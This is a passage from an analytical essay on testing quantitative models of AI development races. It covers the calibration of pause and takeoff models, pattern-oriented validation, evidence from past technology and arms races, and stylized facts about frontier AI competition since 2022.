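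A failure to fit shows that a set of assumptions can't all be true, but not which one is false. The 13-month limit conflicts with the lower end of the AI Futures Project's published median forecasts for this stretch, which Gan reports as 9 to 18 months. Anyone who believes the lower end has to give up another of the model's assumptions. A good candidate is the labs' payoff, which leaves out revenue from customers. Real labs need that revenue, which may stop them from spending 95% of their compute on research. If a nine-month takeoff happened while labs kept serving customers throughout, the model as it stands would be wrong.

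### How the pause gets its date

For the two-country paper, Gan adds a follower whose capability F_B grows through its own research and through diffusion:

dF_B/dt = own research + δ × (F − F_B)

He takes six months, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, as the lag. That puts the follower at −0.0585 on the capability scale when the leader is at 0. He also assumes that the follower is then advancing as fast as the leader was six months earlier, at 0.00763 a month. Many combinations of research and diffusion would produce that speed, but the 12-month catch-up time fixes the split at 0.00141 from the follower's own research and 0.00622 from diffusion. Dividing 0.00622 by 0.00763 gives the 81% diffusion share on which much of the paper depends.

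That share follows from two judgments, one about the lag and one about catch-up time. In the simpler, constant-speed version of the model, a 12-month catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94% if the lag is four months, 80% if it is six and 58% if it is eight. Measuring the lag would narrow this range, but confirming the share would also require separate evidence on catch-up time or on diffusion itself.

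The 18.9-month limit depends on a second set of inputs, which have no targets. Gan chooses nine values for each country's stakes and costs, as well as the length of the pause, the time needed to restart and the time the follower has to respond if the leader cheats. For instance, a country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control if both pause. With a 10% chance of catastrophe and a cost of 0.2, a mutual pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The payoffs used to calculate the flip value of 6.89 months are all worked out this way.

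These calculations use a milder risk than the rest of the paper. They put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if both countries pause and 40% if both race, whereas Gan's takeoff model gives 2.3% for a 36-month pause and 80% for a race. He says the milder figures describe the stakes as governments see them, and he also repeats the calculations with the takeoff model's figures. With an 80% risk, a country that catches its rival cheating and restarts would recover strategic control worth only 0.2 × 2, or 0.4, at an extra development cost of 0.6. It would rather keep waiting, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. As safety research accumulates, a race becomes more survivable and the threat becomes believable, but the pause is then supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the full-speed probability is 25%, the pause is supportable only until month 0.1.

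By contrast, doubling the length of takeoff to 36 months moves the limit only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. A tester should therefore worry less about the length of takeoff than about governments' beliefs about the danger.

### What the calibration is good for

Gan's calibration combines a dozen separate opinions in one system and shows whether they can all be true at once. Under his payoffs, for example, one cannot consistently believe that takeoff will take a year, that it will probably end in disaster and that labs will end up using half their compute for research. Few people would notice that conflict without the model. His labels also make it easy to disagree, since a critic who doubts the 75% can replace it on the interactive page that accompanies each paper.

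The calibration also supports comparisons between scenarios that use the same inputs. Suppose one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule while the others respond as they like. The other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. If the lone lab cuts only to 5% or 10%, it achieves 28% or 30% of the reduction from the matching common rule. The claim that one lab's restraint falls well short of a common rule therefore doesn't depend on how severe the restraint is. Some conclusions hardly depend on the numbers, such as Gan's view that the White House Accord of September 2026 would not slow the race because it leaves labs free to choose their research shares.

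Each comparison still needs to be reported with the condition it assumes. For example, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points if the full-speed probability is 75%, and by 21 points if it is 25%.

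## Using several patterns at once to reject wrong models

Gan's calibration has no spare targets to test it against. Ecologists have a similar difficulty with simulations of forests and animal populations, which contain many uncertain numbers. *Pattern-Oriented Modeling of Agent-Based Complex Systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) combined ecologists' methods into a strategy it called pattern-oriented modelling. A pattern is any recognisable regularity in the data, from a precise average to a rough trend. Pattern-oriented validation rejects model structures that can't reproduce several different observed patterns at once.

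For a race model, the procedure has five steps.

1. Choose patterns at different scales, such as the whole industry, a single developer and the weeks after a single release.
2. Write down what counts as a pass for each pattern before running the model. A rough criterion, such as whether a trend goes the right way, is a good start.
3. Build rival structures and run each across the plausible range of its parameters. The structure is the set of rules for who responds to what, and the parameters are the numbers in those rules.
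4. Keep only the combinations of structure and parameter values that pass every pattern, and use them to answer the original question.
5. Check the survivors against a prediction that played no part in selecting them.

### Why rough patterns can beat one exact fit

Gallagher, Chudzinska and colleagues, in *From theory to practice in pattern-oriented modelling*, distinguish strong patterns, which point clearly to an underlying process, from weak ones, which many different models could produce. Several weak patterns together can be at least as informative as a strong one. A modeller can often adjust one parameter until the model matches one number exactly, but the same setting also has to reproduce the other patterns.

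Gallagher and colleagues give an example from plant ecology. As a crowded stand of plants grows, some die, and the average weight of the rest rises along a characteristic line. A modeller could match that line perfectly by writing it into the model as an equation. But the stand also goes from random to even spacing as plants die, and a model that doesn't include the plants' positions can't reproduce that change.

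This example uses made-up patterns and numbers to show how the method might work for an AI race. The leader gains one point of capability a month, and the follower starts six points, or six months, behind. There are three rival structures.

- **Followers give up.** The follower gains 1 − gap/c points a month and stops altogether once the gap reaches c, which lies between 12 and 48.
- **Followers leapfrog.** Both gain a point a month, but whoever is behind has a 5% chance each month of a breakthrough that puts it b points ahead, with b between 1 and 20.
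- **Followers copy.** The follower gains δ × gap points a month, with δ between 0.05 and 0.5, and does no research of its own.

| Structure (illustration only) | Lag is 3 to 12 months after four years | Lead changes hands within four years | Follower speeds up after a sudden advance by the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | Fail: 16 to 52 months | Fail | Fail: it slows down |
| Leapfrog | Pass if b is 3 to 12 | Pass in 91% of runs | Fail: no change |
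| Copy | Pass if δ is about 0.08 to 0.33 | Fail: copying stops as the gap closes | Pass |

A more precise measurement of the lag would not distinguish leapfrogging from copying. If the lag were exactly seven months, leapfrogging with b = 7 and copying with δ = 1/7 would both fit. But if the leader paused, a leapfrogging follower would draw level within seven months, while a copying follower would still be 1.3 points behind after a year and would never fully catch up. The two cruder patterns, about who leads and what happens after an advance, do distinguish leapfrogging from copying.

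No structure matches all three patterns, so the modeller might try a follower that copies and also has occasional breakthroughs. With δ at 1/6 and b at 6, the lag stays at six months and the combined structure matches all three. But the modeller built it to fit this table, so matching the patterns no longer tests it. Before looking at the data, the modeller should write down a new prediction to test, such as that followers fall further behind in areas where the leader keeps its work secret.

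### The arithmetic of filtering

Suppose a computer draws 10,000 random sets of parameter values for one model structure, and 30% of the sets match each of three patterns. If the patterns are independent, about 3,000 sets match the first pattern, 900 match the first two, and 270, or 2.7%, match all three.

If all three patterns reflect the same fact, a set that passes one passes them all, so 3,000 sets (30%) survive. This could easily happen with the lag in months, the gap in test scores and the number of releases by which the follower trails, since all three may just show that the follower is close. If the patterns are partly related, fewer sets survive than this, but more than if the patterns were independent. For example, if a set that has passed one pattern has a 70% chance of passing the next, 14.7% survive.

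Patterns can also conflict. If a model reproduces one pattern only when the copying rate is in the top 30% of its range, and another only when the rate is in the bottom 30%, then 30% of the parameter sets match each pattern but none match both. The tester can then reject the model's whole structure, at least over the range tried.

If each pattern depends on a different parameter, the modeller can adjust the parameters one at a time until the model matches every pattern, even if its structure is wrong. A small share of surviving parameter settings therefore does not by itself support the structure. Good patterns depend on some of the same parameters without restating the same fact.

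The pass rate also depends on the parameter ranges. Doubling the range of a parameter by adding values that all fail would cut a pass rate from 30% to 15%, although the evidence would be the same. Testers should therefore fix the ranges in advance, then check what the remaining parameter sets imply for the decision. If the 270 remaining sets gave catch-up times from 4 to 14 months, testers still could not tell whether catch-up time exceeds the flip value of 6.89 months in Gan's pause example, even though the patterns had eliminated 97% of the draws.

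### The field vole study

Anyone who tests a published race model has to apply the patterns after the model is finished. Topping, Dalkvist and Grimm (2012) did this in *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model* with a simulation that follows individual field voles, which are small rodents, across a detailed map of farmland. Researchers had used the simulation for years, for example to study the effects of pesticides, but nobody had formally tested it. Topping and colleagues varied 17 parameters and chose four sets of patterns.

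- **Population structure.** A 1968 trapping study in Finland supplied the sex ratio on two dates and the number of females per hectare, which the model had to match to within 2%. It also supplied the mix of ages from May to September.
- **Density.** The model had to match 22 average densities for different habitats and seasons to within a factor of about 1.6 on average.
- **Movement.** A Swedish trapping study showed how far voles moved between captures and how far from their birthplace they settled.
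- **Population cycles.** With changes only to the landscape and the predators, the model had to produce stable five-year cycles, weaker cycles and irregular fluctuations.

The work took about 48,000 runs. Topping and colleagues first simulated the Finnish study site as a block of good habitat surrounded by poor land. The model matched the Finnish data very well, but the same parameters gave "completely unacceptable" densities on a map of Danish farmland. The main cause was a wrong setting for how many voles die while moving to a new territory. If they had tested the model only against the Finnish data, they would have had no reason to doubt that setting. They rebuilt the Finnish landscape from satellite images and tourist descriptions of old woods and orchards, and began again. The final version matched the Finnish age structure less closely than a model fitted to that pattern alone, because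 it had to match the other patterns too.

They also changed the model's rules. An older male could now evict a younger one only if he was at least 30 days older, and each move to a new territory carried a 5.5% risk of death. This made an existing rule about starvation redundant, so they removed it. A rule about infanticide made no difference to any pattern either, but they kept it because field biologists know that it happens and it could matter in sparse populations. Race modellers may face the same choice over sabotage or theft, which may not affect any of the available patterns but could still matter in the situation the model is for.

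Topping and colleagues also checked the fitted territory sizes and ages of first breeding against published field studies. The values were close to the published ones, even though the parameters had been free to vary during fitting. The revised model often had twice as many voles in the best habitats as the old one, but several pesticide assessments hardly changed.

Topping and colleagues thought their Finnish map, which relied on old data, was probably inaccurate in its details, and any errors could have affected the fitted parameters. Over-fitting means adjusting a model to peculiarities of the data that won't recur elsewhere, and they describe this as a passive form of it. A race modeller who reconstructs what a developer knew or could afford several years ago runs the same risk.

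For the movement patterns, the vole modellers simulated the traps as well as the voles, and counted only the animals that came within a metre of a trap. Race modellers should likewise simulate release dates and public test scores that can be compared with the record. Comparing hidden capability levels directly with published scores would confuse a lag in research with a delay in release.

### History-friendly models

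Economists have built models of technological competition that are closer to AI races, and fitted them to the histories of particular industries. Malerba, Nelson, Orsenigo and Winter (1999) introduced the approach in *'History-friendly' models of industry evolution*, with a model of the computer industry. They turned historians' verbal explanations into equations and checked whether the equations could generate the events.

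*History-Friendly models* (Malerba, Nelson and colleagues, 2001) describes a model of the computer industry. Firms spend money on research to make computers cheaper and more powerful. Customers choose partly on quality, but also favour firms that advertise heavily or already have a large market share. Sales bring profits, which pay for more research. Later the microprocessor arrives, and new firms use it to open a market for personal computers. The model has to reproduce a sequence in which one firm, representing IBM, comes to dominate mainframes, keeps that position when the technology changes, and then wins a sizeable but not dominant share of personal computers.

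Malerba and colleagues wanted models to reproduce a sequence of events because they suspected that earlier models had passed too easily. Very different simulations could all reproduce general facts about industries, perhaps because the facts were too vague. A model can fail in more ways when it must reproduce several events in the right order.

The model reproduces the sequence with parameters that reflect the historians' explanations, such as strong customer loyalty in mainframes and weak loyalty in personal computers. Malerba and colleagues then changed the parameters to see whether the proposed causes mattered. With weaker customer loyalty, the mainframe market became less concentrated. When microprocessors arrived earlier, the IBM-like firm failed to win a significant share of personal computers.

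Critics usually object that such a model is tuned to one history. The modellers knew the outcome when they chose the parameters, and they wrote the rule for entering the personal computer market to imitate what IBM did. A match shows that the historians' explanation is coherent, which is roughly what the 1999 paper claims, but other explanations might match equally well. Malerba and colleagues found that a mainframe monopoly still tends to emerge when customers pay more attention to quality, because an early technical lead brings in profits that pay for more research. So a monopoly alone can't show how much customer loyalty mattered. The real history may also have been a fluke, in which case a model that reproduces it every time is wrong.

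*History friendly models* (Capone, Malerba and colleagues, 2019), a retrospective, lists later models of pharmaceuticals, German synthetic dyes, memory chips and mobile communications in China, among others. These make the approach more credible as a way of studying industries, but they lend less support to any single model, because the modellers adapted the rules to each industry. A harder test would keep one model's rules fixed and change only inputs measured in the new industry.

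Capone and colleagues usually analyse averages over many runs, but they also recommend looking at individual runs to see whether the averages represent them fairly. A race modeller should also report how many runs resemble what happened. If the real sequence of leaders appears in 2 runs out of 1,000, the model can produce that sequence but hardly explains it.

### How the method goes wrong

Modellers who choose their patterns after seeing the output can make almost any model look good. Suppose a worthless model has a 30% chance of passing any given pattern, and its owner tries ten independent ones. The model has a 62% chance of passing at least three, compared with a 2.7% chance of passing all three patterns named in advance. Signs of this practice are an undated list of patterns and an absence of failures. Gallagher and colleagues point out that researchers tend to pick patterns they are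 familiar with, so even an honest list can be biased. Letting a sceptic of the model choose some of the patterns would help.

Loose criteria are easiest to spot when a model passes despite an obvious miss. In the vole study, the average longest movement by males was 41.9 metres in the simulation and 28.6 metres in the field. The model still passed because the simulated average only had to be within 19 metres of the field average, which allowed anything from 9.6 to 47.6 metres. As a check, Gallagher and colleagues recommend running the model with an assumption known to be false. If a race model performs just as well when followers can't copy anything, its passes are not evidence about copying.

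Some patterns can't help testers choose between models because every rival reproduces them. One example is "the best available system improves over time", which all three structures in the illustration above would reproduce. Such a pattern is still worth checking, because a failure would probably mean a programming error, but it shouldn't count towards a model's score. Testers can find these patterns by running all the rival structures before they collect any data.

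## What earlier technology races can and cannot test

Many earlier technology races have finished, so testers can compare a race model with them from start to end. Economists have measured how competing firms and scientists behaved in a few fields, and historians have worked through both sides' records of several races between states. The economists' samples are large, but the stakes were much more modest than in races between states, of which there have been only a handful.

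### Do firms that fall behind try harder?

Theorists disagree about how followers behave. In some patent-race models, they drop out or make less effort than the leader. But the economist Jennifer Reinganum concluded in 1983 that a follower has more to gain than the leader from bringing out a better product. Many of the leader's new sales would replace its own earlier ones, whereas the follower would take customers from other firms.

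Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, tested this on makers of computer disk drives and found that firms trailing the leader innovated more, as Reinganum had predicted. He controlled for technological opportunity, shortage of finance and firms entering or leaving the industry. The effect was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers and when there were many entrants. Rivalry should matter less in both situations, so this supports the idea that a firm's position in the race partly determined how much it innovated.

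Lerner's result is evidence against models in which followers readily give up, but a leader can be slow for other reasons. Igami (2013) studied disk drives from 1981 to 1998 and asked why established firms innovated later than new ones. The established firms had lower costs and strong reasons to move first, but fear of taking sales from their own products explained at least 51% of the delay. Gan's model of three AI labs leaves out revenue from existing customers, so it can't reproduce this effect.

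A leader can also be overtaken while trying harder than anyone else. Gilbert, an economist who reviewed decades of research on competition and innovation, imagines a leader with eight rivals that spends twice as much as each of them. If a firm's chance of making the next breakthrough is proportional to its spending, the leader has a 20% chance and the rivals together have 80%. Frequent changes of leader are therefore weak evidence about who is trying hardest.

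Lerner's pattern may not hold even throughout the disk drive industry. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* uses data from 1977 to 1997 to support a model in which small firms market their own innovations when they pioneer a new generation of drives, but leadership persists in mature generations. *Innovation Incentives and Competition in the Hard Disk Drive Industry* (Wu, 2011) compares quarterly increases in firms' maximum drive capacity between 2005 and 2010. For desktop drives, firms that started above the median gained an average of 124 gigabytes, compared with 99 for the others. For notebook drives, the averages were 76 and 40.

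Those averages are weak evidence against Lerner's result. The increases varied so much that chance could easily explain both differences, and a firm with bigger drives adds more gigabytes for the same percentage improvement. Still, anyone who wants to apply Lerner's finding to AI should first check whether it held in the disk drive industry over the following two decades.

### Do rivals respond to each other's spending?

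In many race models, when one rival speeds up, the others respond by speeding up too. Cockburn and Henderson's *Racing to Invest?* (1994) looked for this response in drug discovery, using confidential records from ten pharmaceutical companies. The five American and five European companies did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. They supplied 20 years of figures on spending and results for narrowly defined programmes, such as a single class of antidepressant. Cockburn describes the work in *Risk and Return* (Office of Health Economics, 1999).

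Cockburn compares a winner-takes-all race to a gold rush, in which everyone arrives at once when somebody finds gold, and every nugget one digger finds leaves fewer for the rest. If drug companies are in such a race, their investments should rise together, and each company's success should reduce its rivals' success.

A simple correlation would not be enough to test the first prediction, because companies might all be responding to the same scientific news. Gilbert illustrates the problem using home dishwashers. American dishwasher patents held steady at about 80 a year from 1975 to 1985 and reached about 300 in 2004, while the number of suppliers rose. Competition may have caused the increase, but the technology also changed, and European entrants brought new ideas. To account for such shared news, Cockburn and Henderson identified the 100 most cited life-science papers of each year and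 treated them as events that might prompt every company to invest.

After accounting for such shocks, they found only a weak correlation between companies' investments. In the book, Cockburn reports no correlation at all with rivals' spending. The best predictor of a company's spending on a programme was what it had spent the year before. The second prediction also failed. When competitors' output of important patents per research dollar was 10% above average, a company's own output per dollar was about 2% above average.

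These findings undermine models in which each rival simply matches the others' effort, and support the assumption that knowledge spreads between competitors. They also raise doubts about models in which developers can change speed instantly, as firms can in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Drug companies seldom start or close programmes, and usually keep funding steady for three to five years. If AI developers face similar adjustment costs, a model without them will overstate how quickly developers respond to a rival's sprint or pause.

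Cockburn warns against concluding that drug companies never race. If one runner starts 20 metres ahead and can always see the other, the second may sensibly give up, so their speeds would not rise together even in a race. A model in which followers give up could pass Cockburn and Henderson's test but would have trouble passing Lerner's, which is one reason to test models against several patterns at once. The drug study also covers only the discovery stage, and drug research offers many prizes instead of one.

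### Does a contested prize lead to worse work?

The central assumption of Armstrong's model is that rivals give up safety to get ahead. Structural biology offers a way to measure whether rivals similarly give up quality. Researchers in this field compete to be the first to publish the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They upload their results to the Protein Data Bank, which records dates and objective measures of quality.

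*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) analysed 20,434 of these structures. It estimated each project's potential by predicting its citations from facts scientists could have known before starting. Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were 60% more likely to involve a race than projects at the 10th. Scientists also finished the high-potential projects more than two months sooner, and the quality of those projects was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

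Important proteins might simply be harder to work on. To check this, Hill and Stein used structures from government-funded groups whose job was to cover a wide range of proteins. These groups published only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other researchers, so they had less reason to fear being beaten. The quality of their structures also fell as potential rose, but less steeply than for other researchers. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition, which they estimate lowered the quality of high-potential structures by 0.4 standard deviations and shortened the work by more than four months.

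They also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those told a rival was almost certainly doing similar work expected to finish in 11 months, against 17 months for those told a rival was unlikely. But the first group planned only 3.4% fewer quality checks. When 8,237 researchers in several fields answered the same questions, nearly all the estimated effects were in the same direction. The survey supports the claim that competition reduces care, but not Armstrong's assumption that each unit of safety given up yields one unit of progress.

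Simply comparing structures that turned out to have been in a race with the others would have missed the effect, because the raced structures were only 0.018 standard deviations worse, which is indistinguishable from zero. Scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and they often don't know whether a rival exists. Comparing AI developers' safety work with the number of actual competitors could miss an effect for the same reason.

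Beliefs about the prize can be just as inaccurate. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) identified 1,611 races in which both teams had finished before either result became public. In a survey, 822 scientists put the chance of losing such a race at 27%, but it was 3% in the data. They expected the losing paper to get 59% fewer citations than the winner, but it got 21% fewer. Multiplying the chance of losing by the share of citations lost gives an expected loss of 16% by the scientists' estimates and 0.6% in the data. A race model calibrated to the real prize would predict far too little haste.

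Rushed protein structures also differ from unsafe AI in that other scientists can redo them. Hill and Stein found that later work closed about three quarters of the quality gap, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Nobody could repair an AI catastrophe this way, so the study can't show whether fear of a shared and permanent disaster would make competitors more careful.

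### What states believed about their rivals

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl warn in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new "arms races"* (2022) that Americans have believed in close races that did not exist. One was the race against Germany for the atomic bomb. From 1939, refugee physicists urged the United States to act because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. But the historian Mark Walker showed from German records that in early 1942 the German army concluded a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war. The Allies did not learn how little Germany had achieved until their investigators found documents in Strasbourg in November 1944.

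The other was the missile gap. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, analysts put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25.

Britain had made a similar mistake about battleships, which are much easier to count. In 1909 its government feared that Germany would have 17 dreadnoughts, the most powerful type, by the spring of 1912, but Germany had only nine by then. The British could see ships under construction, but they suspected that Germany was secretly stockpiling guns and armour, so they did not know how fast it could build.

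States have underestimated rivals too. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, American intelligence analysts still thought the most probable date for that bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union also secretly approved a Moon landing programme in 1964, and its officials denied for decades that they had been racing to the Moon.

A race model should therefore separate the real gap from each side's belief about it, and allow each side to overestimate or underestimate the gap. The version of Armstrong's model in which all sides know each other's capabilities fits none of these races.

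False beliefs can also create real competitors. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that an American project to build a decisive AI could provoke China into starting one. He cites the Soviet response to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. The history partly supports him, since the Soviet Union had begun a small atomic project in 1943 but made it an urgent priority only after the United States bombed Hiroshima. A model with a fixed number of competitors can't represent a state that joins because somebody else claimed to be racing.

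### How long followers took

| Achievement | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought in service | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 34 |
| Atomic bomb test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 |
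| People on the Moon | United States, July 1969 | Soviet Union never did it | None |

The four completed lags average 24 months, but the average would be a poor input to a model. It leaves out the Moon race, in which the follower gave up. The satellite lag shows how close two existing programmes were and has little to do with how fast one country could copy the other. None of the lags is a catch-up time as defined for a pause, because the leaders kept working.

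The atomic bomb allows a rough estimate of diffusion. Soviet spies obtained the American design, and David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them. That would have been 66 to 89 months after the American test, instead of the actual 49. If Soviet scientists' own work would have gone at the same pace without spying, then spying supplied 26% to 45% of their progress (1 − 49/66 to 1 − 49/89). The total share from diffusion was probably higher, because the Soviet Union also learned from published American reports and from the fact that a bomb worked.

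### What happened after somebody won

Some race models assume a finish line, and the Moon race had one. NASA's spending peaked in 1966 and was more than a quarter lower by 1969, the year of the first landing. The last landing was in 1972. The Soviet Union's Moon rocket failed on all four launches, and the programme ended in 1974.

In the arms races, learning that the rival was less of a threat did not stop work. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944 because Germany no longer seemed to be a competitor, but the project continued. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles after discovering that there was no missile gap. The naval race had no finishing point and slowed when Germany began to favour its army in 1912. Models with no final prize, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, seem closer to these contests than models in which one side wins everything.

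Being first also brought less control than some race models assume. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, yet it could not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Mateusz adds that the United States failed to achieve its aims in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far more powerful than its opponents. These cases weaken the assumption that any large technical lead is decisive, although they can't rule out a decisive lead in AI.

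Earlier races provide a little evidence about whether competitors slow down for safety. In 1967, during the space race, an American crew died in a fire during a ground test, and a Soviet cosmonaut died on landing. The Americans did not fly another crew for 20 months, nor the Soviets for 18. Both therefore slowed down in the middle of a race, but after accidents that harmed only their own programmes. The Manhattan Project's physicists considered a danger to everyone when they calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and they concluded that it could not. The calculation took only a few people, so it isn't evidence of how much delay they would have accepted to avoid a serious risk.

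### Choosing cases before looking at the results

All the races between states described so far are famous, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose governments began 50 new weapons programmes and a rival responded with its own in ten cases. Historians call those ten "arms races" and write books about them. Somebody who studies only arms races will find that rivals responded every time, when the true rate was 20%. A model calibrated to that sample would give a 100% probability of a Chinese response to an American AI project.

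Selection can also make unrelated factors look related. Suppose 100 rivalries divide into four groups of 25, according to whether the prize was large or small and whether the rivals were close or far apart. Prize and closeness are then unrelated. If historians write only about rivalries with a large prize or close rivals, 75 remain. In that sample, the rivals are close in half of the large-prize rivalries, compared with all of the small-prize ones. A tester would wrongly conclude that large prizes drive rivals apart.

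Hill and Stein could avoid one form of this bias because journals require scientists to upload protein structures before publication, and the data bank later releases them even if no paper appears. About 15% of losing projects were never published, so a study based on journal articles would have missed them.

For races between states or companies, testers can reduce the bias with the following procedure.

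1. Write the inclusion rule first, using only facts known at the start of a case. For example, include every programme between 1900 and 2000 that a government or large company justified by the advantage of being first, provided that at least one rival could have responded.
2. Search for cases that fizzled or never became races. In 1958 an American magazine reported that the Soviet Union was flying a nuclear-powered bomber. It wasn't, and the United States cancelled its own attempt to build one in 1961.
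3. Code each case on the size of the prize, the visibility of progress, the ease of copying and the shared danger. Two people should do this separately, from documents of the time, before they record how the case ended.
4. Code what each side believed separately from what was true.
5. Keep some cases aside to test the model after choosing its structure.

The table gives an illustrative coding. Another coder might reasonably change several entries.

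| Case | Prize for being first | Visibility of progress | Ease of copying | Shared danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnoughts | Medium | High for ships, low for building capacity | Medium | Low |
| Atomic bomb | Very large | Very low | Medium: design easy, materials hard | High |
| Long-range missiles | Large | Low until satellites | Medium | High |
| Moon landing | Medium: prestige | High for one side, low for the other | Low | Low |
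| Nuclear-powered bomber | Medium | Very low | Low | Medium |
| Biological weapons | Small | Very low | High | High |
| Disk drives | Medium, soon lost | High | High | None |
| New drugs | Many separate prizes | Medium | Medium | None |
| Protein structures | Small | Very low until release | High | None |

Biological weapons belong in the sample because the United States renounced them in 1969 while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. Many race models assume that AI combines a very large prize, easy copying and a high shared danger, and no case in the table has all three. A tester can study these features one or two at a time, but has to extrapolate to the combination.

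### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI development resembles these cases in several ways. It has few leading competitors, they keep much of their work secret, knowledge leaks between them, and people use the threat of a rival to argue for going faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies two dangers that an AI race shares with past arms races. A rival may overtake you, and the race may start a war. The paper regards a third danger, losing control to systems far more intelligent than people, as new. It also points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals are at least as likely to misjudge the gap between them as they were in 1909 or 1957.

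The comparison is weaker in other respects. A dreadnought was useful only to a navy, but AI is a general-purpose technology that developers can sell throughout the economy while they work on the next version, so they have many prizes to win along the way. Disk drives and drugs may be better precedents here than the atomic bomb.

AI is also software, so anyone who steals a finished system needs only enough computers to run it. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had the American bomb design but still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. The time rivals took to catch up in the battleship and nuclear races could therefore be far longer than the time needed to catch up by stealing an AI system. A thief who wanted to develop the system further would still need computing power and skilled staff.

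The most serious difference from earlier races, such as the one in disk drives, is that AI can do AI research. If a leading AI system speeds up its developer's research, a small lead could grow by itself, and followers might fall further behind even while trying harder, contrary to what Lerner's result suggests. None of the earlier races can test how strong this effect would be.

The old races are still worth studying, because modellers have already borrowed many assumptions from patent races, and governments will go on citing the Manhattan Project whether or not anyone has checked the comparison. Old races are also better at ruling out general claims than at confirming specific forecasts. The drug companies are a counterexample to the assumption that competitors always match each other's spending, so a modeller who makes that assumption has to explain why AI developers would behave differently.

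Hill and Stein name three conditions for their result to hold in another field: researchers must agree about which projects are valuable, losing must carry a real penalty, and quality must come mainly from steady work instead of lucky breakthroughs. Testers can check whether AI safety work meets each condition before assuming that competition will reduce it.

Earlier races can also show whether a model's conclusion depends on an optimistic input. If the diffusion share in Gan's pause example is halved, it falls within the range estimated above for Soviet atomic spying, and the supportable pause drops from 18.9 months to 2.5. Anyone who relies on the 18.9-month figure should have evidence that AI developers learn much more from their rivals than Soviet physicists learned from spies, even though the Soviet estimate does not measure diffusion in AI.

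## Assembling the facts of frontier AI competition since 2022

AI developers' behaviour since 2022 is the only evidence of competition over AI itself, so it deserves more weight than evidence from competition over battleships or disk drives. But the record is short, covers few companies and consists largely of their own announcements. Anyone testing a model of the race against it has to extract stylized facts and leave out popular claims that nobody has measured properly.

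### Tests for admitting a fact

A candidate fact should pass four tests.

1. At least two independent sources support it. Ten news stories that repeat one company's statement count as one source.
2. It has a measure that two people would apply in the same way.
3. It survives a change of period. The tester moves the start and end dates and checks that the direction stays the same.
4. At least one serious race model would have produced something different.

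The claim that developers release models at ever shorter intervals fails the second test, because a company can shorten its intervals by splitting one release into two. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the interval between whole-numbered versions fell only from 33 months to 29. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 came out one month apart, in November and December 2025.

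The time needed to gain a fixed amount of capability is a better measure than the interval between releases. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 standard tests into one scale, the best models gained about 15 points a year from April 2024 to early 2026, or five points every four months on average. The trend was nearly linear. A tester should drop the claim about release intervals.

### Leaders and followers

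Stanford University surveys the field each year in its AI Index. Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), a summary of the latest edition, reports that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek briefly matched the best American model in February 2025. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model by 2.7% on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

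When scores are this close, random error alone can change the apparent leader. If two developers were exactly tied and each monthly rating had an independent error, the apparent leader would change about five or six times in a year. Testers should therefore count a change only when the new lead exceeds the margin of error.

Which developer leads also depends on the measure. Anthropic led on Arena in March 2026, but up to February its models had never risen above the trend line of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while OpenAI's and Google's had. It is safer to say only that more than one developer has held the lead since 2024. That counts against models in which an early lead settles the race, and against models in which followers only copy and so never overtake.

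In some patent-race models, firms that fall far enough behind drop out. Meta was five months behind the frontier at its closest in 2024 and 19.5 months behind in February 2026, according to the same index. Its capital spending still rose from $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, according to its accounts. This is good evidence against those models, but Meta also buys computers for advertising and social networks. The index also covers only released AI models, so a company's measured lag grows by a month for every month it releases nothing.

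Some followers have left the race. Inflection AI largely stopped competing in March 2024, when Microsoft hired most of its staff. The fact should therefore be stated only for well-funded followers, which have stayed in and spent more. To avoid missing the dropouts, testers should start from a list of developers active at the beginning of 2023, not a list of those still competing.

### The growing pool of computing power

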